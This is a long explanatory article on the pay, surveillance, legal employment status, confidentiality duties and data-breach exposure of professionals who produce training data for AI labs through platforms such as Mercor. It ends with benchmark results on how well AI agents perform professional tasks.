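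The new rate was also below the minimum wage in several states, including California, where it was $16.50 at the time. In a Slack message that Dzieza quotes, a supervisor explained that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states but would let existing workers there continue at $16 if they wished. Minimum-wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors, so the legality of the rate depends on whether these workers really were contractors. Anthropic, which was not the client here, told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour, the same as Nova's rate.

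Katya also received the invitation but turned it down. She thought Mercor was testing how little it could pay without harming the data. Her education and Lindsay's decades of experience made no difference to the rate, because tagging videos required neither. A lawyer who takes general work between legal projects can expect the same rate as anyone else doing that work.

The reports on Nova don't show who benefited from the pay cut. If 5,000 people each worked 20 hours a week, paying them $5 less an hour would save $500,000 a week. Mercor would have kept all of that if Meta still paid it the same hourly rate, and none if that rate also fell by $5.

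Platforms don't publish how much they charge labs on top of contractors' pay, so Helen can't tell what share of the lab's money she receives either. If a platform kept a hypothetical 30% of the lab's payment, the lab would pay about $571 for an hour of work that earns Helen $400.

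## What are the working conditions, and are these people employees?

Mercor could cut thousands of people's pay from $21 to $16 an hour because it hires them as contractors and can end their work at any time. Its lawyers, consultants and screenwriters usually earn more but work on the same terms. *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

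### Sudden starts and stops

Katya, the former journalist, enjoyed her first Mercor project. Two days after she joined, Mercor paused it, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. She had been counting on the money for the first and last month's rent on an apartment. Mercor's next offer reached her at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. She signed, had an onboarding call 45 minutes later, and worked until she couldn't stay awake.

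On that second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors raced to claim them while a bar on the screen showed how many remained. Katya started leaving the dinner table when a notification arrived. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. Once it started, tasks could arrive at 7 in the evening, and she recalled screaming at her son because he couldn't find something for school.

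Much of this irregularity comes from labs buying data in batches and pausing after each one. About half a dozen AI companies buy in bulk, through contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. After a pause, a lab that had wanted chemists may ask only for organic chemists, or switch to another platform. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that platforms often get little warning themselves. A purchase can fall through after the platform has trained a thousand people for it, so platforms avoid promising contractors anything.

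Platforms also have a reason to recruit more people than they need. A larger group finishes each batch faster, and contractors cost nothing while they wait because the platforms owe them no benefits. Helen could ignore a batch of tasks at 7 in the evening because she had her legal-aid salary, but Mimi needed the money.

Contractors may not be told that their work has ended. On Data Annotation Tech, the platform Surge AI's contractors use, people log in one day to an empty task list, which they call "the dash of death". This happened to a Texan with a master's degree in divinity who had been teaching voice models to sound suitably sad or cheerful. The support button no longer worked when he tried it, and he never learned why Surge had dropped him.

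### Monitoring and management

Mercor tracks work time with a program called Insightful. According to Chris, the television producer, it recorded his work to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. Mimi objected that she couldn't charge for making coffee or stretching a sore back.

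Data companies say they use the software to count hours accurately and catch people who use AI. Both aims are legitimate, but typing is a poor measure of expert work. A lawyer checking whether a precedent supports a claim might read for 20 minutes without touching the keyboard, so people who read carefully would look idle more often.

Time targets add to the pressure. The retail expert was first given eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. Chris noticed that colleagues who posted on Slack that a difficult task had taken them too long were gone by the next day. He himself worked unpaid with the tracker off, so Mercor couldn't see how long his tasks really took. If many people did the same, a target that was too short would have looked achievable.

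Contractors from several professions complained about inexperienced managers who contradicted each other and required Zoom meetings for supposedly flexible work. When Chris asked for guidance, he got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". A lawyer described messages at 6 a.m. and said contractors believed Mercor would replace anyone who was slow to respond.

Secrecy makes it harder for contractors to share information with each other. They are so afraid of breaking their confidentiality agreements that they invent codenames for projects that already have one, such as "Poe" for Raven. Secrecy can also leave people unsure what they are agreeing to. In a suit filed in December 2025, a man alleged that he learned only after accepting a Mercor project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. He alleged that he risked losing access to the platform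 if he refused, and so had to "choose between being paid and being humiliated".

### Contractors who like the work

Some workers in the same investigation were satisfied, at least for a time. Katya found her first project fun and very well paid, and compared it to "having a real job". People who joined Mercor during its early expansion said it treated them well. They earned more than on other platforms and could ask human supervisors questions, while competitors often managed workers by algorithm. One chemist found a series of paid projects that included demonstrating poker and singing.

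Some projects last for months. According to Futurism, video editor Katie Williams had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months when the Wall Street Journal interviewed her. Moneywise, summarising Bloomberg's reporting from early 2026, says some people welcome AI training as a new kind of gig work, while others complain of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle".

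Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether the contractor has other income. If a project stops, Melania Poonacha, the hospital doctor, loses only some side income, while Mercor was Chris's only source of income. The two could work on the same project under the same manager and honestly give opposite accounts of it.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, described the work as project-based contracting that "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and attributed many complaints to people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair reply to someone surprised when a project ends, but a weaker one to complaints about monitoring, compulsory meetings and unpaid hours, because people associate those conditions with employment, and the contractors don't have employees' pay protections.

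Katya eventually applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she expected lower pay but a predictable weekly schedule. Then she got a phone alert that one of her Mercor projects had resumed.

### How common are these conditions?

Nobody can answer that question from thirty interviews, because people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a journalist than people who are happy with the work and don't want to break a confidentiality agreement.

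The main survey of American data workers, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, has a similar weakness. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers, interviewed 15 in depth, and concluded that the poor conditions known from data work in poorer countries are also widespread in the United States.

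The figures that Futurism attributes to the labour researcher Tim Newman appear to come from this survey. If so, the 86% who had struggled to pay their bills would be about 138 people, and the nearly one quarter on public assistance would be just under 40. The sample of 160 wasn't random, so the usual margin of error, about 5 percentage points for the first figure, doesn't apply. In the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA invited people to take part voluntarily and told them that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power", which gave someone content with a side job little reason to spend ten minutes on it.

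The complaints are probably not isolated, given accounts from elsewhere. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, draws on contact with more than 200 data workers on four continents and reports that many in Europe and the United States are not paid for training, meetings, breaks or conversations with managers. Mercor could provide much better evidence because it has time records to the second for thousands of people. Those records would show how often projects stop early and how often contractors exceed their targets, but not how long people work with the tracker off.

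### When a contractor is legally an employee

Helen's agreement with Mercor may call her an independent contractor, but a court can disregard that label and consider how she actually works. If she is legally an employee, Mercor has misclassified her and may owe her back pay. Her status can differ from one law to another, so she could be an employee under California's wage law and a contractor for federal purposes.

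California's rule is called the ABC test, and it starts from the presumption that a worker is an employee. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by lawyers who are suing several data platforms, a company has to prove three things to overcome it:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control in doing the work.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
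- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Fixed hours, compulsory meetings and software that prompts a worker about every pause in typing all make part A hard for a platform to prove. Freedom to choose her hours and turn down projects would help the platform. Detailed instructions about a rubric are more ambiguous. Any client may specify the product it wants, as a law firm does when it hires a translator, but dictating how and when someone must produce it is closer to what an employer does.

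Part B may be even harder to meet. Helen makes training data, which is what a data platform sells. Mercor, which began as a recruitment business, could reply that it is a marketplace that introduces experts to labs. Uber made a similar argument about its drivers, and a California court rejected it in 2020. The drivers stayed contractors only because the state's voters then approved an exemption for them, which doesn't cover people who train AI.

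Helen would probably count as an employee under part C too, because she has a salaried job and no practice of her own. A lawyer who runs her own firm is a closer case. In the suits against Mercor, workers describe AI training as "an entirely new kind of work" that the company teaches them and they can do only on its platform. If a court accepts that, owning a law firm wouldn't make her an independent producer of rubrics.

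The company has to prove all three parts to treat Helen as a contractor in California. Even if it removed the time tracker, let her work whenever she liked and required no meetings, she could still be an employee because of parts B and C.

California exempts several occupations from the ABC test, including state-licensed lawyers, engineers and accountants who are practising their profession. Courts judge them by an older, more flexible test that gives most weight to how much control the hiring company has over the work. It is unclear whether a lawyer who grades an AI model's memo is practising law, since she has no client and advises nobody. The exemption for doctors covers services provided to or by a health care organisation, so it seems to leave out work for a data platform.

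Licensed professionals can bring misclassification claims. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies on such cases, describes a class action filed in February 2026 by a licensed physician in South Carolina who had worked remotely for Mochi Health, a telehealth company, for three months. The physician alleges that Mochi misclassified its health care providers as contractors. The case is only a partial parallel to AI training, because seeing patients by video is much closer to ordinary medical practice than grading a chatbot is.

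### The new federal rule

Federal wage law uses a different test, and the government is changing it. In its *Final Rule* (2026), announced on 19 November, the U.S. Department of Labor asks whether a worker is in business for herself or depends economically on the company for work. The new rule, which the department based on one it adopted in 2021, replaces a 2024 version. Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, explains that the new rule has five factors, and that the two that count most are how much control the company has over the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. If both indicate the same status, that is probably the worker's status. The 2024 rule had six factors and ranked none above the others.

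Someone like Chris, whom managers timed, monitored and hurried along, looks like an employee on the first factor, control. He probably looks like one on the second, opportunity for profit, too. Under the 2021 rule, a person who could raise their earnings only by working longer or faster had no real opportunity for profit, and an hourly contractor is in that position. A lawyer paid $1,950 per task is also in that position to some extent, because she can earn more only by finishing each task sooner.

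The two main factors conflict in Helen's case. She controls which evenings she works and could also work for Surge AI, which suggests that she is a contractor, but she has no chance of profit, which suggests that she is an employee. The remaining factors in the 2021 rule were the skill required, the permanence of the relationship, and whether the work formed part of an integrated production process. Her specialised training and the three-week project would support contractor status, while her work's place in a process shared by writers, reviewers and graders would support employee status. On balance, a court would probably treat her as a contractor under federal law, although California's test would make her an employee unless its exemption for lawyers applied.

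The rule takes effect 60 days after the government publishes it, so it can't apply before mid-January 2027. Randall notes that it includes examples about people who work through digital platforms. The rule doesn't override state law or change how the tax authorities classify workers. The Department of Labor had already told its investigators in May 2025 to stop using the 2024 rule, so part of the change has already happened in practice.

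### What employee status would be worth

Employee status would matter most to the lowest-paid. Take a hypothetical Californian on Mercor's Nova project who worked 50 hours in one week of late 2025, with the tracker off for 10 of them. At $16 an hour, Mercor would have paid her for 40 hours:

40 × $16 = $640

As an employee, she would have been entitled to the state minimum of $16.50, and to time and a half for the extra hours if Mercor knew or should have known about them:

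(40 × $16.50) + (10 × $24.75) = $907.50

That is 42% more. Almost all of the difference comes from the unpaid hours, and only $20 from the higher minimum wage.

Helen would gain much less in proportion. If she earned $4,000 for 10 hours at $400, an employer would pay about $306 in payroll tax that she now pays herself. She might also recover some expenses, since California employers must reimburse necessary ones and some listings require contractors to own a particular computer. But minimum-wage law would make little difference to someone earning $400 an hour, and federal law excludes lawyers and doctors from minimum wage and overtime while practising their professions. American employers can usually lay people off without notice, so she could still lose her work if a project were cancelled, though she might then qualify for unemployment benefit.

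### The lawsuits

Workers have tested these arguments against several platforms, so far without a reported court decision on whether people who train AI are employees.

| Company | Court and date | Main claim | Response and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | San Francisco Superior Court, December 2024 | Misclassification, with close monitoring and docked pay | Denied liability; $12.5 million settlement with preliminary approval |
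| Surge AI | San Francisco Superior Court, May 2025 | Deliberate misclassification, with no minimum wage or overtime | No reported ruling |
| Mercor | Three class actions, late 2025 to early 2026 | Misclassification despite "extraordinary control" | Calls the work project-based contracting; no reported ruling |
| Mercor | Federal court in Texas, May 2026 | Misclassification of more than 30,000 people | Asked for arbitration; no reported ruling |
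| Handshake | Individual disputes over pay | Withheld payment for finished work | Cited contract violations; at least one contractor reportedly received the money |

The case against Scale AI has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, alleged that the company recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour and flexible schedules, then used software to reduce or deny their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also said software regularly took screenshots of contractors' computers, and he called Scale's control "Orwellian". Other workers sued within weeks. Some said Scale had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

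The $12.5 million settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by a firm that represents workers, argues that Scale settled because it would have struggled to meet parts A and B of the state's test. That may be right, but companies also settle cases they expect to win, to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The settlement is modest for a company investors valued at more than $29 billion. If 20,000 people qualified and lawyers received a third of the fund, the average payment would be about $417.

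Surge's contractors made similar allegations in the same court five months after the first Scale suit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that they accused the company of gaining a "major windfall in labor costs". The contractors are also seeking pay for time spent in training.

Mercor faces the most suits, not counting separate ones over a data breach. The Texas case, *White v. Mercor.io*, involves the most people. It alleges that Mercor treated more than 30,000 people as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. Mercor's first defence was to ask the judge, in June 2026, to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*.

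Arbitration means a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a court. If the contract also bars group claims, as the Supreme Court allowed employers to do in 2018, each worker has to proceed alone. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $417, and a win would usually apply only to the person who brought the claim. Mercor could therefore defeat the class action without a judge deciding whether its contractors are employees.

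The Handshake disputes are about unpaid work rather than employee status. Five contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended their accounts without warning over the winter of 2025–26 and withheld thousands of dollars in total. Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, an extract from that report, lists the company's reasons, including discrepancies in people's credentials, work from outside the United States, and tasks that took three to four times as long as the benchmark. The first two could justify ending a contract. Refusing all payment because someone was slow is harder to defend, particularly if, as one contractor claimed, nobody raised the problem at the time.

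McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* explains that employee status would matter because a contractor's right to payment depends mainly on the contract, so the platform can cite a violation and withhold payment. California employers, by contrast, must pay an employee for the hours she worked, even if they then fire her for working too slowly.

More cases are likely. Kartikey Pradhan, a lawyer at Kaufman Dolowich, told the legal newspaper The Recorder in July 2026 that he expected such suits to gain traction in California, where many AI startups are based.

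### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive probably covers much of this work when people do it in the EU. It applies to companies that use electronic means to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, and that use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, and the company can be based elsewhere. The directive would seem to cover a lawyer in Dublin who writes rubrics for an American platform that tracks her time. It would not cover Helen, who works in the United States.

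Under the directive, a court must presume that the Dublin lawyer is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. Each country defines direction and control in its own way, so the presumption is less automatic than California's. Second-by-second monitoring and compulsory meetings would help her establish the presumption, while a platform that let her work as she pleased might avoid it.

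Some of the directive's protections also apply to genuine contractors. Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's account, and the platform must give written reasons if an automated system contributed to the decision. These rules would help a European in the position of the Texan with the empty task list. Platforms must also give people a way to contact each other privately. Mercor removed that option when it moved its video taggers to Nova.

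Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. In any country that missed the deadline, a contractor generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to wait for the national law.

Strict rules in one place may also push the work to another. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, told Dzieza that data workers are in some ways in a weaker position than Uber drivers, because Uber needs drivers in a particular city, while a data platform can recruit wherever people accept lower pay. This risk is greatest for general work such as tagging videos. A lab that wants rubrics on American civil rights law can't easily replace Helen with someone abroad, but it can replace her with a lawyer in another state. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggests that professionals may need union-like organisations that collectively own the data their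 members produce, so that companies can't bargain with each person separately.

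## What happens to client secrets and contractors' own data?

Acemoglu's proposal is about bargaining over data that professionals produce, but they aren't free to sell everything they know. After eight years at a legal-aid office, Helen can sell a lab her explanation of why claims against cities fail, but not information about the clients whose claims failed, even though a lab might pay for either.

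### What an expert may sell

Statutes and court decisions are public, so Helen can write as many tasks about them as she likes. She is also free to use her skill in applying them. Under New York's professional rules, confidential information doesn't ordinarily include a lawyer's "legal knowledge or legal research". Platforms mostly advertise for this knowledge and skill. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* describes work such as telling controlling precedent from persuasive authority, which doesn't require a client's file.

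But commentary on the law may belong to someone else. The startup Ross Intelligence trained its legal search tool on questions and answers that contracted lawyers had prepared using Westlaw headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors add to court decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 headnotes, and Ross appealed.

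Helen's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything in her case files. Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which the states have adopted with variations, forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's representation without the client's informed consent, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a death. Lawyers may also disclose what they need to in order to represent the client, but selling a training task doesn't serve the client.

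The confidentiality rule for lawyers is much broader than attorney-client privilege, which only keeps certain communications out of evidence. According to the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), the rule normally covers even the client's name and the transcript of a public hearing, and it still applies after the case ends.

Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* explains that the model rules treat *using* a former client's information differently from revealing it. A lawyer may use it as long as doing so doesn't disadvantage the former client. If a police department once deleted body-camera footage before Helen asked for it, she can write a criterion that rewards asking for footage early, but she can't describe the case that taught her this.

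A consultant's slides or an engineer's code usually belong to the employer, which owns the copyright in what employees write for their jobs. These documents may also contain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A banker who changes jobs can keep using her skill at valuing companies but can't take the bank's valuation model, even if she built it.

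No bar opinion from 2025 or 2026 appears to address lawyers who train AI models for pay. Recent guidance is about lawyers who use AI in their practice. Internet for Lawyers (2026) lists state bar documents such as Alaska's April 2025 opinion, under which lawyers should understand the technology, check its output and protect confidences. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, covers competence, verification, client consent and fees. Helen therefore has to work out her position from the general rules.

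### A past case with the names changed

Suppose Helen once represented a school nurse in a small town. A sheriff's deputy, working off duty as a pharmacy guard, detained the nurse for four hours over a prescription she had collected for a pupil. The nurse sued, and the county settled. The hard question was whether the deputy had acted as an officer or as the pharmacy's employee, and a model might get that kind of question wrong. Helen changes every name, leaves out the town and turns the case into a training task.

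A reader could still find the nurse by searching public court records. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a few details can narrow the search.

| Detail in the task | Lawsuits that still fit |
|---|---|
| Someone sued a county in this state for unlawful detention | 140 |
| The officer was off duty | 9 |
| He was guarding a pharmacy | 2 |
| The client was a school nurse | 1 |

Once readers have identified the nurse, they also learn whatever else Helen included. If the client in the task hesitates to sue because she was once addicted to painkillers, they learn something that may never have been in the court record. A quicker way to identify the nurse is through Helen. The platform knows who wrote the task, and anyone who knows where Helen worked can look up her cases.

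Under the bar association's test, a lawyer may use a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that someone could work out the client's identity or the situation involved. A comment on North Dakota's own rule, published by the state's courts, has the same wording. The association was writing about listservs, the email groups where lawyers ask each other for advice, but it applies the same principles to other settings. The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* describes a revised version of the opinion that keeps the rule.

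The association's main worry about listservs is that a lawyer can't know who will read a post or stop them from passing it on. A reader might even represent the other side. Training tasks have the same problem, because they go to reviewers, platform staff and a lab whose name Helen may not know. A model trained on the text may also repeat parts of it, although this is most likely with text that appears many times in the training data. The association advised in 2024 that lawyers need informed consent before entering client information into an AI tool that learns from it. The need for consent seems even clearer when a lawyer sells the information as training data.

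Calling the task a hypothetical wouldn't protect Helen either, as The Law for Lawyers Today (2018) explains in a post on an earlier bar association opinion. That opinion mentions an Illinois public defender who blogged about clients, identifying them by first name or jail identification number. The state's supreme court suspended her for 60 days.

Helen would be safer starting from the legal question and inventing the facts. She could keep the problem of the off-duty officer but set it at a football stadium, with a student accused of using a stolen ticket. Unusual facts often make a question hard for a model, but the bar association warns that they also make a client easier to identify, so the real cases that would make the best "stumpers" are probably the least safe for Helen to use.

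Helen could instead ask the nurse for permission. She would have to explain the risks and the alternatives, and she couldn't treat silence as consent. It is hard to explain the risks properly if Helen doesn't know which lab will get the task, or if her agreement with the platform forbids her to name the lab.

### Working for a client's opponent

The same secrecy makes conflicts of interest harder to check. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else, or her own interests, will materially limit her work for a client. A training contract could create either kind of risk.

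Suppose a tenant asks Helen to sue Meta because a landlord used its advertising tools to hide a flat from families with children. Helen also earns $2,000 a month from a project for an unnamed lab. If that lab is Meta, she may be reluctant to press the case hard. The closest comparison in the rules is probably a lawyer who discusses a job with a client's opponent, which North Dakota Courts (2016) say could materially limit the lawyer's representation of the client.

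Helen could sometimes continue if the tenant gave informed consent in writing, but neither of them can tell from a codename whether a conflict exists. Before signing, she would be wise to ask the platform whether the lab is one of the companies her clients are suing. If the platform won't answer, she should probably turn the project down.

### Patient records

Doctors have more precise rules for removing patients' identities from records. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, allows two methods. In the first, a suitably qualified person determines that the risk of identifying the patient is very small and documents the reasons. The second is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, all dates more exact than a year, and most locations smaller than a state. The hospital or clinic must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could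 identify the patient.

That last condition matters for rare cases. Suppose a pediatrician treated a three-year-old with an unusual metabolic disease, and the parents had appealed for help on local television. If she knows that viewers would recognise the child from the state, year, age and diagnosis, the record isn't anonymous, even if she has removed everything on the list.

A pediatrician may not have the right to sell even an anonymous record. Hospitals give doctors access to charts to treat patients, and opening them for a side job would normally break the hospital's rules and probably federal law. Selling identifiable records generally requires each patient's written authorisation, and someone who discloses them illegally for commercial gain can face up to ten years in prison. The pediatrician can avoid these problems by inventing a toddler with realistic symptoms and test results,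 since her knowledge of the disease is her own.

### Requests for real files

Real work files are tempting to AI labs because invented ones take time to make and may be too tidy. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, a summary of a Wired report, OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for work they had produced in current or past jobs. Contractors had to include the original request with the finished work so that the data captured the workplace context. OpenAI wanted the files themselves rather than descriptions of them, and Storyboard18's summary of the request lists Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories.

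OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information before uploading anything, and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Legal experts objected that this relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential. I think the objection is strong, because a contractor who wants to be paid has a reason to decide that a file is clean, and the employer it came from has no chance to disagree. Even with the names removed, a company's expansion plan may itself be the secret, and the employer may still own the copyright.

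OpenAI had already used real work in a more controlled way for its *GDPval* test. Experts based the tasks on their own work products, and their previous employers included the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Justice. *GDPval* uses made-up names for private individuals and leaves out tasks that require personally identifiable information. OpenAI also removed details that could identify the experts from the tasks it published. These safeguards mainly protect people, so a supplier's price list could still be confidential even after OpenAI had removed every name.

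Mercor promises lawyers in its listing *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)* that their work won't involve access to confidential information from any employer, client or institution. The promise covers the material Mercor gives them but doesn't cover anything they might add from memory. Mercor also favours lawyers who did their own drafting recently enough to explain their reasoning, and readers may recognise a recent case more easily.

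### The breach at Mercor

Mercor also holds a great deal of information about the contractors themselves. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, free software that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. They did this through another piece of software that LiteLLM relied on. When a company installed the altered version, the malicious code could collect passwords and access keys from its systems, and the attackers could then use the keys to get in.

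This is called a supply-chain attack because the attackers reach a company through software it already trusts. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations.

Mercor had confirmed by 2 April that it was one of them. According to The Record, a group called TeamPCP reportedly attacked LiteLLM, but a different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Hagberg, Mercor's spokesperson, said the company had "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident" and had hired outside investigators. She didn't immediately respond to questions about the Lapsus$ claim.

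Later estimates of the theft were much larger. ComplianceHub, a website on data regulation, lists an alleged 211 gigabytes from a user database, 939 gigabytes of source code, and roughly three terabytes of files that included interview videos and passports. Those files make up almost three quarters of the total, which is about 4.15 terabytes. Mercor doesn't appear to have confirmed these figures, but the hackers did offer some evidence. Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that they shared Slack data, support tickets and videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

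The Wall Street Journal, in an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website, reports that facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers were also allegedly exposed. The screenshots could be a serious problem for lawyers and doctors. If Helen answers a legal-aid client's email while the time tracker is running, a screenshot might show the client's name and problem, giving Mercor confidential information that she never put in a task. Lawyers must also take reasonable care to prevent accidental disclosure, so she should use a separate computer for training work, or at least close everything else first.

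It is less clear what the labs lost. Fortune (2026) described reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, but called them unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) went further, stating that the attack had exposed the labs' training methods. Stolen source code and Slack messages could well reveal how a lab organises its projects, but they are weaker evidence that its training methods were exposed than a leaked set of rubrics would be.

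### Meta's withdrawal and the lawsuits

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days of the confirmation, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) also reported, citing Wired. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated the breach. Contractors on Meta's projects presumably lost work during the pause, though they had no part in choosing Mercor's software.

Meta's pause seems to have become permanent. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) wrote in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its customers. By then Mercor was discussing new funding at twice its previous valuation, so losing Meta hadn't put investors off.

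Contractors began suing almost immediately, and several filed class actions in federal court in Northern California on 1 April, according to HR Dive. It reports that the court had at least four such cases that month. The number had reached at least seven by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One suit covers more than 40,000 people.

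The main claim is that Mercor failed to protect people's data. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence, breach of privacy, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment among the legal grounds. A suit filed on 21 April also alleges that, before the breach, Mercor compiled information from vetting applicants, including background checks, and shared it with partners in violation of federal rules. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, announces a class action filed the same day, which may be the same suit.

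Proving harm may be the plaintiffs' hardest task. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and someone whose passport scan was stolen may not have lost any money yet. Evidence that the hackers published the data would help. California residents may have an easier route. When a company's poor security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, state law lets them claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a financial loss. If 8,000 of the 40,000 people lived in California and won, the total would be between $800,000 and $6.4 million.

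Mercor may also try to move the claims into private arbitration, as it has in the Texas misclassification case. The lawsuits appear to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling or settlement.

### Why a data platform is an attractive target

Mercor's ordinary hiring process gathers nearly everything an identity thief needs. For Helen, that includes her identity document, selfie video, tax form, past addresses and recorded interview. She could replace a stolen passport but not her face or voice. With the recording, a criminal could make a convincing fake video of her and try to pass a bank's identity check. The criminal could also apply to another data platform as Helen, since her bar licence would pass a background check.

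A competitor that obtained a lab's stolen prompts and rubrics would learn which tasks the lab's model fails, which professions the lab is preparing for, and how it defines a good answer. The competitor could also train its own model on the rubrics without paying any experts. If test rubrics leak, a model trained on them can score high without being any better at the work, so the lab would need to buy new ones.

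Several labs use the same platforms, so one successful attack could reach material from all of them. Attacking a platform may also be easier than attacking the labs directly. Mercor, for example, had grown extremely fast and had to give tens of thousands of people access to its systems.

A platform could limit the damage from a breach by storing less data. It has little use for a passport scan or selfie video once it has confirmed someone's identity, although it has to keep tax records for several years. It could also keep each lab's projects on separate systems with separate access keys, so that a thief who stole one lab's keys couldn't open another lab's projects.

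## Are the experts training their own replacements?

A lab pays for Helen's rubrics because they help a model do more of what she does. Whether she is training her own replacement depends on whether models can do a lawyer's tasks, whether that is enough to do a lawyer's job, and whether employers are hiring fewer people because of it. The evidence is much stronger for tasks than for jobs or hiring.

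### Tests of professional tasks

Mercor's APEX-Agents is probably the most relevant public test, because its tasks come from people in professions that labs hire to train models. Vidgen and colleagues collected 480 tasks, 160 each from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, across 33 simulated workplaces. The experts estimated that a task would take a professional one to two hours on average, though the law tasks averaged 2.4. An agent gets one written instruction and access to all the workplace's files and software, but it can't ask for clarification. In 422 tasks it only has to reply with a message, such as a ratio or a legal conclusion. In the other 58 it has to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

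The main score, Pass@1, is the chance that an agent passes a randomly chosen task on a single attempt. To pass, the agent must meet all of the task's criteria, which average about four per task. In January 2026, the best score was 24.0% overall and 25.9% in law.

The agents were also inconsistent. Over eight attempts at each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. The lower figure matters more to a firm that wants to rely on an agent without redoing its work.

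Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Date | Version of the test | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| Summer 2026 | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| Early September 2026 | Revised, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Late November 2026 | Revised | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The summer figure comes from Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* and the latest from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The rise from 24% to 84% overstates how much the models improved, because the clearer tasks in the September revision raised scores overall, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 43.5% on the original test and 65.8% on Mercor's leaderboard in late September. Still, the best score nearly doubled on the original version within months and rose almost 16 points on the revised one in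 under three months.

What the 84.2% measures is also slightly unclear. Bennett and colleagues ranked agents by tasks passed, whereas Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the leaderboard's primary measure as the average percentage of criteria met. If the November figure is such an average, the share of tasks passed is lower. Agents were also still inconsistent in September, when the most consistent one, GPT-6 Astra, passed 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

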